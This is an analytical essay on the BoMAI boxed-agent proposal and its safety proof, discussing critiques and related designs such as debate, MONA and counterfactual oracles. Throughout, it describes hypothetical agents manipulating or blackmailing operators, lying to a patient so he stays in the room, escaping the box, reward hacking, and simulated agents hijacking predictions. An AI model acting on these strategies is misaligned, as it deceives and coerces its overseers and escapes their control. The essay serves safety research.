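An agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to change the outside world, so Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious". The proof combines three facts:

1. With probability 1, the top world-model is ε-accurate in every episode after some point. This is Hutter's result again.
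2. With probability 1, every model that is ε-accurate and non-benign uses more space than μ. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
3. With a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, the top world-model uses no more space than μ in every episode after some point. This is a lemma that Cohen and colleagues prove separately.

Suppose all three hold, but the top model is non-benign infinitely often. Take one of those episodes late enough for facts 1 and 3 to apply. The top model is accurate, so by fact 2 it uses more space than μ, which contradicts fact 3. The top model must therefore be benign from some episode onwards.

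The lemma behind fact 3 relies on β. Infinitely many models use more space than μ, so their combined starting weight could be large even if each one starts with far less weight than μ. Cohen and colleagues therefore pool these models and compare their total starting weight with that of μ. If μ starts with more than *c* times the weight of the pool, the chance that a model from the pool ranks first infinitely often is less than 1/*c*.

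Suppose that, under the simpler prior, a world-model's weight is β^ℓ times a weight for its program, the program weights add up to 1, and the true program's weight is one in a million. The ratio of μ's weight to the pool's is then (1 − β)/β divided by a million. With β = 1/2, the pool outweighs μ by a million to one, even though each rival with a program as likely as the true one starts with less weight than μ. With β equal to one in a billion, μ outweighs the pool by about a thousand to one, and the chance of failure is below 0.1%. A program that describes the real world would surely start with a far smaller weight than one in a million, so β would have to be far smaller too.

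### The order of the limits and the word "eventually"

The designers have to choose β before they switch BoMAI on. For any nonzero chance of failure they are willing to accept, some β is small enough. They then have to wait for episode *i*₀, which depends on β and on what happens in the room. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular β will succeed, and failure would mean that a non-benign model keeps coming top forever.

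The two limits cannot be swapped. If β shrinks towards zero while the episode is fixed at 1,000, the greatest weight goes to the models that use the least memory among those not yet ruled out. These models may predict very badly, and the Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models, so the proof does not show that the model with the greatest weight is benign.

A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely, but it can also keep BoMAI relying on crude models for longer. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude model of the room, and predicts each episode twice as well. The true model catches up after 1,000 episodes if β is 1/2, but only after about 30,000 if β is one in a billion.

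No formula gives *i*₀. Hutter shows why with a sequence whose first *n* digits are 1 and the rest 0. Someone who prefers the simpler hypothesis that every digit is 1 will be wrong about the future until digit *n* + 1 arrives, and *n* can be as large as you like. There are bounds for predictions over a fixed number of steps, but they are weak for a predictor that uses one model at a time. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, found that its bound is exponentially larger than the bound for a predictor that averages over all its models. If the true model starts with a weight of 2⁻³⁰, Hutter's bounds on the total expected error in predicting one step ahead are about 21 for the average and about 23 billion for the single model. These are upper limits, so BoMAI might learn much faster, but its operators couldn't tell, because they cannot see from outside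 whether the top model is benign.

An earlier version of the design shows how little a result that holds only in the limit can guarantee. In 2019, Cohen's prior penalised computing time instead of memory. Christiano pointed out that a world-model could compute its predictions for the first *N* episodes in advance and store them in a table, which would add only a few bits to its description and avoid most of the penalty. He estimated that the penalty would start to matter only when *N* exceeded the busy beaver function of 10¹². The busy beaver function grows faster than any computable function. Cohen agreed, though the theorem about the limit still held. He and his colleagues later replaced the prior.

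Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI is unlikely to make elaborate plans for the outside world before *i*₀. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make such plans. The rule is simple, and operators could deliberately teach it in the mentor's episodes. This argument is plausible for plans that need further rewards from the operator. It is weaker for the memory problem, because the stored-reward model also predicts zeros when the door opens and nobody tampers afterwards, so the agent's early safety in that case depends on the prior.

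Cohen also considered letting the mentor run the first *E* episodes, however many that took. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, still working with the earlier prior, he concluded that this would not remove the risky period. BoMAI's predictions about its own policy are properly tested only once it takes over, so a later handover also delays when they become reliable. He expected BoMAI to be dangerous in that period only if it was confused, like a self-driving car that misreads the road, and he could not think of a dangerous world-model that was likely to rank highest. He gave little weight to his failure to think of one, because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

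## Where could the safety proof fail?

The proof of Theorem 5 relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every world-model that predicts accurately and is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. If this assumption is false, the theorem does not apply to BoMAI. Even if it is true, the theorem covers only an ideal agent that no computer can run, and only after an initial number of episodes that nobody can calculate.

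### Does a harmful world-model need more memory?

Cohen and colleagues tested a looser claim, that larger environments take more memory to model, on OpenAI Gym. Researchers use this collection of small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, to compare learning programs. In September 2019, Cohen's team selected the programs on its public leaderboard that used a neural network and scored above the median. For each task, they picked the program with the smallest network, measured by the number of artificial neurons in its widest hidden layer. They measured the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. They excluded tasks where the program sees raw pixels, because that count would mean little there, leaving ten tasks.

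| Task | Numbers describing the state | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker Hardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that the tasks are in the same order in both. Cohen and colleagues say that this does not settle whether the assumption holds. They present the result mostly to show that experiments can provide evidence about the assumption.

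Network width is a weak proxy for the memory of a world-model. Several of the programs use methods such as deep Q-learning, which estimate how good each action is without predicting what the environment will do next, so their networks are not world-models. A network without feedback connections also keeps no information from one step to the next, whereas BoMAI's memory cells have to hold the state of the room throughout an episode. Programmers often choose a round number like 64 for the width, usually without checking whether a smaller one would work. The networks for the two Bipedal Walker tasks differ in width by a factor of four, even though the tasks have the same number of state variables.

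The comparison also doesn't match the assumption, which concerns two models of the same room, one of which also tracks events outside it. Cohen and colleagues say they would need to test whether an environment that strictly contains another takes more memory to model, but they had found no existing data on this. Someone could run a small version of the test with little compute by finding the smallest network that predicts one pendulum to a given accuracy, then the smallest that predicts both that pendulum and a second one next to it. The result would probably support the assumption, but only for the easy case in which the larger model has to simulate the extra part in full.

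A harmful world-model might need only a rule of thumb. The stored-reward model only has to predict that an operator who leaves in a certain state of mind will tamper with the memory, and the true model already tracks his state of mind to predict what he types. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made the related point that the operator thinks about what will happen after he leaves, so a model that simulates his thoughts already contains a rough forecast of the outside world. Cohen agreed that some of the work of simulating the operator could also help predict the outside world, but he expected an accurate model to need many outside events that the operator never thinks about. They were discussing an older assumption about computing time, which Cohen wanted to derive from a more basic principle, but he could not find a way to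 formalise one. The same shortcut would also save memory.

The assumption also only requires a world-model to be accurate about what follows from BoMAI's own policy. Another commenter described a world-model that predicts rewards correctly for some actions and immediately predicts zero for all the others. BoMAI would never choose the others, so it would not find out that the zeros were wrong, and the model could remain top-ranked forever, provided it predicted correctly for the mentor's usual actions. Such a model can use less memory than the true one. If predicting the operator's reaction to an insult takes 50 more memory cells than predicting anything else, a model that predicts zero for insults saves those 50 cells.

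A commenter worried that whatever decides which actions get a zero can steer BoMAI. Cohen replied that the model is benign unless it picks those actions for their effects outside the room, and that his assumption rules out any model that does. The second claim restates the assumption without defending it.

The definition of a benign model has a gap. A model's predicted rewards only have to match the probabilities of a real-world feature that doesn't depend on what the episode's actions cause outside the room, and Cohen and colleagues let any function of the state of the world count as a feature. In the earlier example, manipulating the operator gives each stored reward a 90% chance of rising from 0.4 to 1. The computer in the room logs what the agent has printed, and suppose that the last digit of a sensitive thermometer in the room is random. A feature could then equal 1 if the log shows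 manipulation and the digit is not 0, and 0.4 if the log shows manipulation and the digit is 0. This feature depends only on things in the room, and its probabilities are exactly those that the stored-reward model predicts. The stored-reward model therefore technically meets the definition of benign, although an agent that planned with it would still manipulate the operator.

The same construction works for any world-model, so the theorem, read literally, puts no limit on what the agent does. Cohen and colleagues clearly mean something narrower, since they say some non-benign models model nothing "recognizable". When a reader raised a similar worry about the 2019 version, Cohen answered that there are only finitely many short English sentences, but the assumption that relied on English descriptions was dropped with the old prior. Bringing back such a rule would exclude the thermometer feature.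 It might also make the Space Requirements Assumption false, because an accurate model with odd predictions for untried actions would then match no simple feature and so count as non-benign, and such a model can need less memory than the true one.

The idea behind the prior could still work despite this problem, since penalising memory may still count against models that track the outside world. But the proof would need a restated definition that covers exactly the dangerous models, and a new argument for the assumption.

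### Reasoning agents inside simple hypotheses

Christiano had argued before BoMAI that the simplest program that predicts a box might not be a physical model of the box. BoMAI's world-models include every program of a certain form, and some short programs simulate whole worlds with simple laws. One such world is a version of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules) with some randomness added. Given enough time, intelligent beings might evolve there and notice that something outside treats part of their world as a series of predictions. They could predict BoMAI's room accurately until their world became the top-ranked model, and then change a prediction to influence what BoMAI does. Wei Dai, who won the largest prize Cohen gave for a comment under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, described an alien superintelligence that waits and then gets BoMAI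 to print something that takes over the operator's mind.

The argument depends on how long the competing programs are. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down, while a practical model of the room takes a million because it consists of many approximations. A prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit gives the practical model 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight than a 1,000-bit program. A program that contains reasoning agents can stay short because the agents can discover the physics and work out the approximations. Wei Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that solves problems as they arise, rather than a list of solutions.

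Cohen replied that, whatever method the agents use to predict the room, a program containing only that method should be simpler than one that also contains a plan to betray BoMAI. Wei Dai answered that describing the agents may be the shortest way to describe the method. Cohen was also 97% confident that running the predictions inside a simulated world would at least halve their speed, which mattered because the prior at that time penalised computing time. Christiano objected that a program could give the agents direct control of the underlying machine, and then there would be no slowdown.

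Another reply is that BoMAI uses a single model. If an agent averaged over all its hypotheses, simulated agents who controlled a tenth of the total weight might influence it. In BoMAI they cannot pool their weight across hypotheses, because one hypothesis has to rank first by itself. Christiano doubted that this helps much, since the same argument suggests that the top-ranked model will usually contain agents. Cohen eventually estimated perhaps a one in five chance that such agents would at some point dominate the original design, called that very high for practical purposes, and conceded the point.

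Cohen and his colleagues have since replaced that prior with the one that penalises memory. Wei Dai had worried that an ordinary computer would take exponentially long to simulate quantum physics, so the true model would rank far below quick approximations invented by agents. The new prior reduces this problem, because such a simulation needs much less memory than time. But Cohen's reply about slowness no longer works, because the new prior does not penalise time. The simulated world could run on the unlimited tape between episodes, where its inhabitants could study the last episode for as long as they liked and prepare a compact predictor for the next. The predictor would have to fit on the limited tape, and the prior would penalise the cells it used. But a compact approximation could still use far fewer cells than an exact simulation of the room, and the prior would then rank the agents'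 predictor above the true model.

None of this contradicts the theorem's claim about the long run. The agents' hypothesis loses weight when they make a false prediction about an action that BoMAI then takes, so the theorem is consistent, as Christiano put it, with their causing trouble any finite number of times. Suppose their hypothesis starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the truth, and each false prediction divides that ratio by 500. The hypothesis would still outweigh the truth after 11 false predictions. A successful manipulation might not reduce the ratio at all, because if the agents predict a reward of 1 and the manipulated operator types 1, the prediction was correct.

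### Before the guarantee holds

The theorem is about an endless series of episodes, and Cohen and colleagues state that it assumes nobody has tampered with the computer. It would still be true if BoMAI did irreversible damage in episode 12. Christiano thought safety in the limit was easier to prove than it looked, because the proof can assume that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way.

*How BoMAI Might fail* illustrates this with an imagined angel who stops every attempted takeover of the world at the moment the episode ends. BoMAI eventually learns that these plans bring no extra reward and gives them up, so the angel has to intervene only a finite number of times. No such angel exists, so one of the early attempts may succeed.

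According to the essay, such plans also disappear more slowly when they reduce the agent's reward by less. For example, suppose a learner compares average rewards, and the total reward for an episode varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5. If preparing a takeover lowers that total by 1 point, the learner needs about 25 episodes of each plan before the uncertainty in each average falls to the size of the difference. If it lowers the total by 0.1 points, the learner needs about 2,500.

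Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn the rule about the door early. They also offer a more general intuition that an agent which almost certainly becomes unambitious doesn't do so by accident, so everything must be pushing it in that direction throughout its life. Wei Dai objected that this would be misleading if simulated agents could control BoMAI in the meantime. Cohen agreed, but did not expect simulated agents to gain control. The history of the design also counts against the intuition. The 2019 prior came with a similar theorem, but Christiano estimated that its penalty would have had no effect for longer than any real agent could run.

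Wei Dai asked for either a guarantee that covers every episode or a limit on the total harm. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen suggested a less formal approach. The designers would start with a penalty so severe that BoMAI could use only crude models, which he expected to make it useless but not dangerous. They would then gradually allow models that do more computation until it reached human-level performance. Wei Dai pointed out that they would need to know in advance how far they could go, because overshooting could be dangerous. He also noted that the penalty applies once while evidence keeps accumulating, so even a severe penalty only delays the more complex models. Cohen replied that the penalty only has to outweigh any advantage in simplicity that a harmful model has over an equally accurate harmless one. That is a good answer for the long run, but the designers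 still would not know whether the models that rank first in the meantime are safe.

Cohen and colleagues call their case for the early period "hand-waving". They suggest that an unconvinced reader can still value BoMAI as progress, since nobody had proved even eventual unambitiousness for any other algorithm for general intelligence. This is a reasonable claim about theory in 2021, but it doesn't give an operator reason to believe that the first episode is safe.

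### From the ideal agent to a trained one

BoMAI's planning alone is computationally infeasible. With two possible actions and an episode of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, sequences of actions to evaluate, and BoMAI would have far more than two options at each step because its actions are whole pieces of text. Christiano thought that a group of 2¹⁰⁰ people could do at least as well, since they could carry out the same search by hand. His more serious objection was that if an algorithm becomes safe only by requiring an infeasible amount of computation, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to anything people could build.

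Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, which searches every line of play in a game to the end. Nobody can run minimax for a whole game of chess, but they think nobody could have conceived of the program AlphaZero without it. The comparison works better for ability than for safety, because AlphaZero became extremely strong without inheriting minimax's guarantee of perfect play. A practical version of BoMAI could likewise be very capable without the safety theorem applying to it. Cohen accepted in the forum discussion that every approximation would need checking, mainly in case it introduced "optimization daemons", meaning parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. He left that work for later.

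A developer today would probably approximate BoMAI by training a neural network on the rewards. BoMAI's algorithm is written to count only the current episode's reward, whereas a trained network would have at most a learned tendency to do so. If nothing done in one episode affects the next, a network that maximizes the current episode's reward behaves identically to one that maximizes all future reward, so training under those conditions cannot distinguish them.

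A reader of *How BoMAI Might fail* disagreed with its author about a similar case. The reader held that a trained agent is motivated only to use the patterns of thought that earned reward in training, not to maximise reward, so it would not be drawn to breaking out of the box, which never earned any. The author replied that doing whatever maximises the current in one wire of the reward circuit is also a pattern of thought that would have earned full reward in training. Both descriptions fit the same training record, and the theorem does not address the empirical question of which one a real network would follow.

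Developers can also favour a longer horizon unintentionally. Suppose they train ten copies of an agent, each only on the rewards of the current episode, and after 1,000 episodes keep the copy with the highest total. Nine copies earn 70 points per episode. The tenth gives up 2 points in each episode to flatter the operator, whose better mood adds 5 points to the next episode, so it averages about 73. Training within the episode discourages the flattery, but the developers' choice between copies rewards it. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop of selection can lead learners to exploit the way their choices change the data they later receive.

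A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested that agents in different episodes might cooperate. The agent in episode 117 might reason that the agents in episodes 116 and 118 think as it does, and give up some reward to help its successor because it expects its predecessor to have done the same. A chain of short-sighted agents would then behave like a single agent with long-term goals. Cohen answered that BoMAI cannot do this, because it evaluates each action only by what the action causes within the episode. That is true of the algorithm as he defined it, but a trained network might evaluate its actions differently.

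*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to train agents with a shorter horizon still. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives each action credit for

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved prospects for later steps. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they should.

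Suppose an agent writes a marking scheme in its first step and an answer in its second. The answer gets a mark of 0.6 under a strict scheme and 0.9 under a lenient one. Ordinary training credits the first step with that later mark, so the agent learns to write lenient schemes. Under MONA, the reward for the first step is only the overseer's approval, perhaps 0.8 for the strict scheme and 0.3 for the lenient one, so the agent learns to write strict schemes.

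*MONA* presents its method as a trade-off that reduces reward hacking that takes several steps to set up but leaves hacking within a single step, which should be easier to deal with. BoMAI's horizon permits the agent to manipulate the operator gradually over an episode. Applying the method to BoMAI would remove the training pressure to do this, but a single persuasive message could still work. The method limits only the planning that optimisation causes, so it gives no assurance about a network that has acquired long-term aims another way, such as from the human writing it was first trained on.

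### If the agent does not want to leave, why lock it in?

In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the reader who distrusted the box argued to Cohen that having both a secure box and a safe agent seems redundant. The box does not have to be secure if the AI does not want to get out, and the AI does not have to be safe if it cannot get out, though it won't be very useful then.

The dilemma treats the agent's wish to leave and the strength of the walls as independent. In BoMAI the first depends on the second, as the four possible combinations show:

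| | The room is sealed until the episode ends | The room leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent counts only this episode's reward** | Nothing outside can raise its reward in time | It gains from a helper outside who can reach the reward during the episode |
| **The agent counts all future reward** | It gains from sending the operator out with a task | It gains from acting outside at any time |

Only the top left cell removes the incentive, and it requires both the walls and the myopia.

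One reader doubted that the walls kept the agent contained and thought the operator acted as a safety valve. He argued that as long as manipulating the operator is the easiest way to get full reward, the agent will never attempt anything harder, including escape. But it will also never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator, and if the designers make the operator harder to manipulate, some other route to reward may become the easiest. Cohen disagreed, saying that the agent lacks goals for the outside world if and only if the box is secure.

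Cohen has the stronger argument, because an agent that maximises expected reward prefers any increase in it, however small. If a manipulated operator would type 1 at every step with a probability of 99.98%, and a helper outside could fix the rewards at 1 with a probability of 99.99%, the agent prefers the helper. The reader himself mentioned this kind of case as an exception. An easily manipulated operator therefore reduces the agent's incentive to attack the walls but doesn't remove it.

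Someone else in the thread asked whether the box has to work, or whether the agent need only believe that it does. A false belief might last, since BoMAI tests only its predictions about the actions it actually takes, but the theorem would no longer apply. The Space Requirements Assumption implies that the true environment is benign. In a leaky room it is not, so a more accurate world-model would make the agent more dangerous.

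The second half of the dilemma still applies in the early episodes. Until BoMAI has learned that nothing outside the box can raise its reward, it may try to escape, and the walls must then hold it in. They can do that only until the operator opens the door.

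## What leaves the room when the door opens?

The operator leaves with everything the agent has told him. He may have a research proposal in his notes, a new opinion of a colleague, or a plan to phone somebody. BoMAI's walls only delay these effects. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that nobody can rule out side effects of what happens in the room, because they are "the only reason it's useful".

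### Harm as a by-product

An agent can cause harm outside the box deliberately, by choosing its words for their effects after the door opens, or incidentally, by choosing them only for reward. Suppose an operator asks how to invest his savings. One agent recommends a bad fund because his losses will help it later. Another recommends the same fund because the advice sounds clever and he will enter a reward of 1. If Theorem 5 holds, BoMAI eventually stops behaving like the first agent, but the theorem does not cover the second.

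Wei Dai gave a medical example in the comments. Suppose an operator describes chest pains and asks the agent whether he needs emergency treatment. He does, but if the agent tells him so, he will leave and it will get no reward for the remaining steps. If it says no, he may stay and keep typing rewards. The agent doesn't benefit from his illness itself, but it has an incentive to lie so that he stays.

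The example counts against Cohen and colleagues' claim in the 2019 paper that the agent would continue to do whatever task people wanted. Cohen conceded that the claim was "a bit sloppy". The operator must be able to score the task without leaving the room, so he can ask for an answer that sounds plausible to him, but not for the true answer to a hard question. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode whenever he likes, so that the agent would have no reason to keep him in the room. That would help the patient only if he stopped to enter the reward before leaving.

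Wei Dai was more worried about ideas that spread. An agent might persuade the operator of a worldview in which he ought to be generous to it, or give him answers that feel so insightful that he wants to share them. Cohen replied that surprising things mostly happen only when something optimises for them, and that the agent has no reason to give a devoted operator the skills to take over the world. This is a good argument against that specific catastrophe, but a weaker one against an idea that merely spreads, because an idea that captivates one person is more likely than most to captivate others.

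Cohen expected manipulating the operator to be hard compared with other tasks. Wei Dai thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis, or persuasion of the kind he described, would be the best way to get maximum reward if episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen proposed dividing the room and having a second person watch the operator, with no power except to end the episode. If manipulation still succeeded, the designers could change the arrangement and try again.

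Wei Dai objected that each new attempt is another chance to find a catastrophic form of manipulation. If each form that gets through has a 2% chance of being catastrophic, a project that gives up after the first runs a 2% risk, while one that fixes the problem each time and continues through 30 forms runs a risk of about 45%.

### Answers that only have to convince

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that correct answers earn more reward only as far as the operator can recognise them. They do not consider this dangerous, so they think people can tinker with the design until it works. If a solution turns out to be faulty, the team goes back in with a better understanding of the problem and evaluates a new proposal. In the next episode, the team asks BoMAI for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If the argument persuades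 them, they return better prepared to judge the next proposal.

The argument against the proposal also only has to be convincing. Wei Dai pointed out that the team would therefore need another episode to ask for a rebuttal, then one for a rebuttal of that, and so on. If each claim has three possible replies and the exchange goes six replies deep, the team would have 1,093 claims to examine, which would take about three years at one a day. Cohen agreed that the search grows exponentially, but he expected the team to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good, so the agent would find that correct reasoning was a good way to convince them. Wei Dai thought a human judge might instead have many weaknesses for the agent to exploit.

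The method makes sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. A useless cancer drug fails in the laboratory, and the researcher comes back knowing more. But Cohen also said he would ask BoMAI how to make a safe AGI without a box. If a team built an AGI from a convincing but wrong answer, it might not get a second attempt. Even if the agent has no aims outside the room, the danger of a wrong answer depends on what people do with it.

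### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten damage outside the box unless the operator gives it high rewards, and it would have no incentive to disable the threat because it doesn't care about the outside world. They reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves, since the agent can affect the outside only through him. They add that a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most believable one available to the agent.

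The first reply works if the operator would have to carry out the threat knowingly. Cohen and colleagues accept that he might also do so unknowingly, in which case he cannot tell which of his ordinary actions to avoid. Doing nothing also fails against a danger that is already outside. Suppose engineers built a bridge from a convincing but flawed design that the agent produced in episode 4. In episode 9, the agent offers to name the flaw in return for a reward of 1 at every step. The agent had no reason to plant the flaw, but it can now use the flaw to gain reward, and the bridge may fall if the operator does nothing.

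The second reply limits only how much damage the agent would threaten. A believable threat to one family could earn the agent just as much reward. Giving in is easy for the operator at the time, since he only has to type some 1s, but the agent then learns that threats earn more reward than work.

### How persuasive AI text is now

How serious these worries are depends on how much text on a screen can influence its reader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

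The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control chats, and the AI models beat them by another 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

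The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and readers mostly couldn't tell them apart.

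In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This experiment is probably the closest match to the sealed room, because typing a reward is also an easy action that someone takes right after reading a persuasive text.

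A September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence of how the AI might still influence the operator after he leaves. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation. They took no measurements in between, so the follow-up does not show what an operator might do on the evening he leaves.

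The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. A trained operator who knew he was talking to one might resist better. But he would also talk to the agent for hours over many episodes, and the agent would have learned from how earlier operators responded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. The informal AI-box role-plays are consistent with these results but measure much less.

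The result on volume supports Wei Dai's suggestion to limit the length of answers and episodes. If the agent took 90 seconds to write each 50-word message and the operator took as long to reply, the agent would write about 1,000 words in an hour. That might remove its advantage over a skilled human persuader, though the coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points at about that pace.

### Two agents in one room

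Cohen and colleagues describe two variants of BoMAI that are meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. The first uses debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A person asks a yes-or-no question, two agents argue about it in text, and the person reads their arguments and decides the answer. One agent gets the reward if the person decides yes, and the other gets it if the person decides no. The hope is that an equally clever opponent will usually expose a false argument.

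Outside a box, either debater could gain by seizing power and settling the debate in its own favour. Cohen and colleagues therefore put both agents and the operator in the sealed room, and both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This mostly removes the incentive to drive the operator out, but it does not deter a debater that is certain to lose anyway.

Wei Dai asked what the operator should do if debater A warns that debater B is taking over the operator's mind and that he must stop reading B's messages. If the operator obeys, any debater can silence its opponent with the same warning, but if he keeps reading, the warning may be true. Cohen suggested that the operator stop reading B and give A a 25% chance of winning. But then a debater that is manipulating the operator still wins 75% of the time when its opponent exposes it.

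Cohen next proposed making A explain what B is doing and letting B respond. This works only if exposing a manipulation is easier than carrying one out. Wei Dai found no argument for that in the debate paper, and he compared the operator to a computer with a software bug, which an attacker can exploit whatever anyone else says. Cohen had little to add. The persuasion experiments don't settle the question either, because they included no one to challenge the AI's claims.

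### Rewarding better forecasts

The second variant replaces the reward with a score for the operator's forecasts. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters *q*, his probability that the event will happen. The agent also receives a log showing which earlier events happened. The agent chooses its words to maximise the expected score, which is log *q* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) if it doesn't.

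Suppose the agent gives the event a 90% chance. With natural logarithms, its expected score is −0.69 if the operator enters 50%, −0.33 if he enters 90%, and −0.47 if he enters 99%. It therefore does best by making him exactly as confident as it is. It also will not try to make events come true, because it predicts the log as a sequence of entries that its own actions do not affect. The design still needs the walls, because without them the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

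An operator can make good forecasts without understanding the subject well. Cohen described an earlier version in which the operator might have to judge whether some chemical would suppress a particular protein. He thought that with an obvious scoring rule, the agent would tell the operator to predict that every chemical will fail, because most do. If the forecasts could be about anything, an agent asked about curing cancer might teach economics instead, because the operator knew least about that subject. Cohen hoped that better scoring rules and more relevant forecasts would fix these problems, but he did not claim much confidence in the approach.

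### Choosing from a short list

Other designs restrict the answer itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle that can only choose from a list of answers people have checked in advance. If the list has 1,024 entries, each answer carries 10 bits. At one episode a day, that comes to 3,650 bits a year, or about 456 characters of ordinary text.

A single 10-bit answer can decide which of 1,024 reactor designs a company builds. The protection comes from engineers checking the designs, not from the small number of bits. If the engineers missed serious flaws in ten designs, a random choice would pick one of those ten about 1% of the time. But if the operator rewards the agent for choosing cheap designs, and the flaws make those ten cheap, the agent may pick one of them every time.

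Answers that are safe alone can also be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each oracle has 32 permitted messages, but together they can form 1,024 pairs that nobody has checked. One of those pairs might persuade someone to release both oracles. The designers can prevent this by verifying and rewarding the first half before they ask for the second, but some questions don't divide that way.

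These oracles also get their rewards differently from BoMAI. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle predicts which company's shares will do best over the coming week, and its reward depends on how that company ranks when the week ends. Investors who hear the prediction may push the price up and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same when people know it. In BoMAI's room, waiting a week for the result would let the answer affect the reward through the outside world, so the operator would have to judge the choice before leaving, by how good it looked.

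### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence readers without limiting the length of the answer. It works like this:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random process decides whether to erase it.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
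3. Occasionally there is an erasure. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

If the oracle predicts *o* and the true value is *F*, a suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

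Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for published predictions could have predicted 10.5 and been exactly right. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones, as intended.

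The oracle learns only when an answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 1,000 lessons take about 100,000 questions. After an erasure, someone has to find out the true answer, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors then test that treatment. People also cannot put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

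*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people would not have to discard real answers. It also points out that people often want a prediction to make itself false. A warning about a weak dam is most useful if someone repairs the dam, but an oracle rewarded when its published predictions come true would lose reward by giving that warning.

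### Answers that a machine can check

If an answer comes with a formal proof, a program called a proof checker can verify it, so the answer doesn't have to persuade anyone. The checker tests whether each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The agent could receive a reward of 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. People could then rely on the theorem without reading the proof, and if the proof stayed in the box, only the one-bit verdict would come out.

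The agent would have a reason to exploit any bug in the checker, so a builder might run two checkers written by different teams. People also have to state the problem formally, and they can state the wrong one. A proof that a program never crashes does not show that the program does what its users need. No proof can establish that a drug is safe, because nobody has a complete formal description of the human body.

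Physical tests can determine the reward for some of these tasks. Cohen suggested a system that reads the agent's text as the recipe for a protein, makes the protein, measures one of its properties and sets the reward accordingly. No human judge has to be in the room, but the agent's output includes new molecules as well as text. Cohen noted that this makes the quality of the walls matter more.
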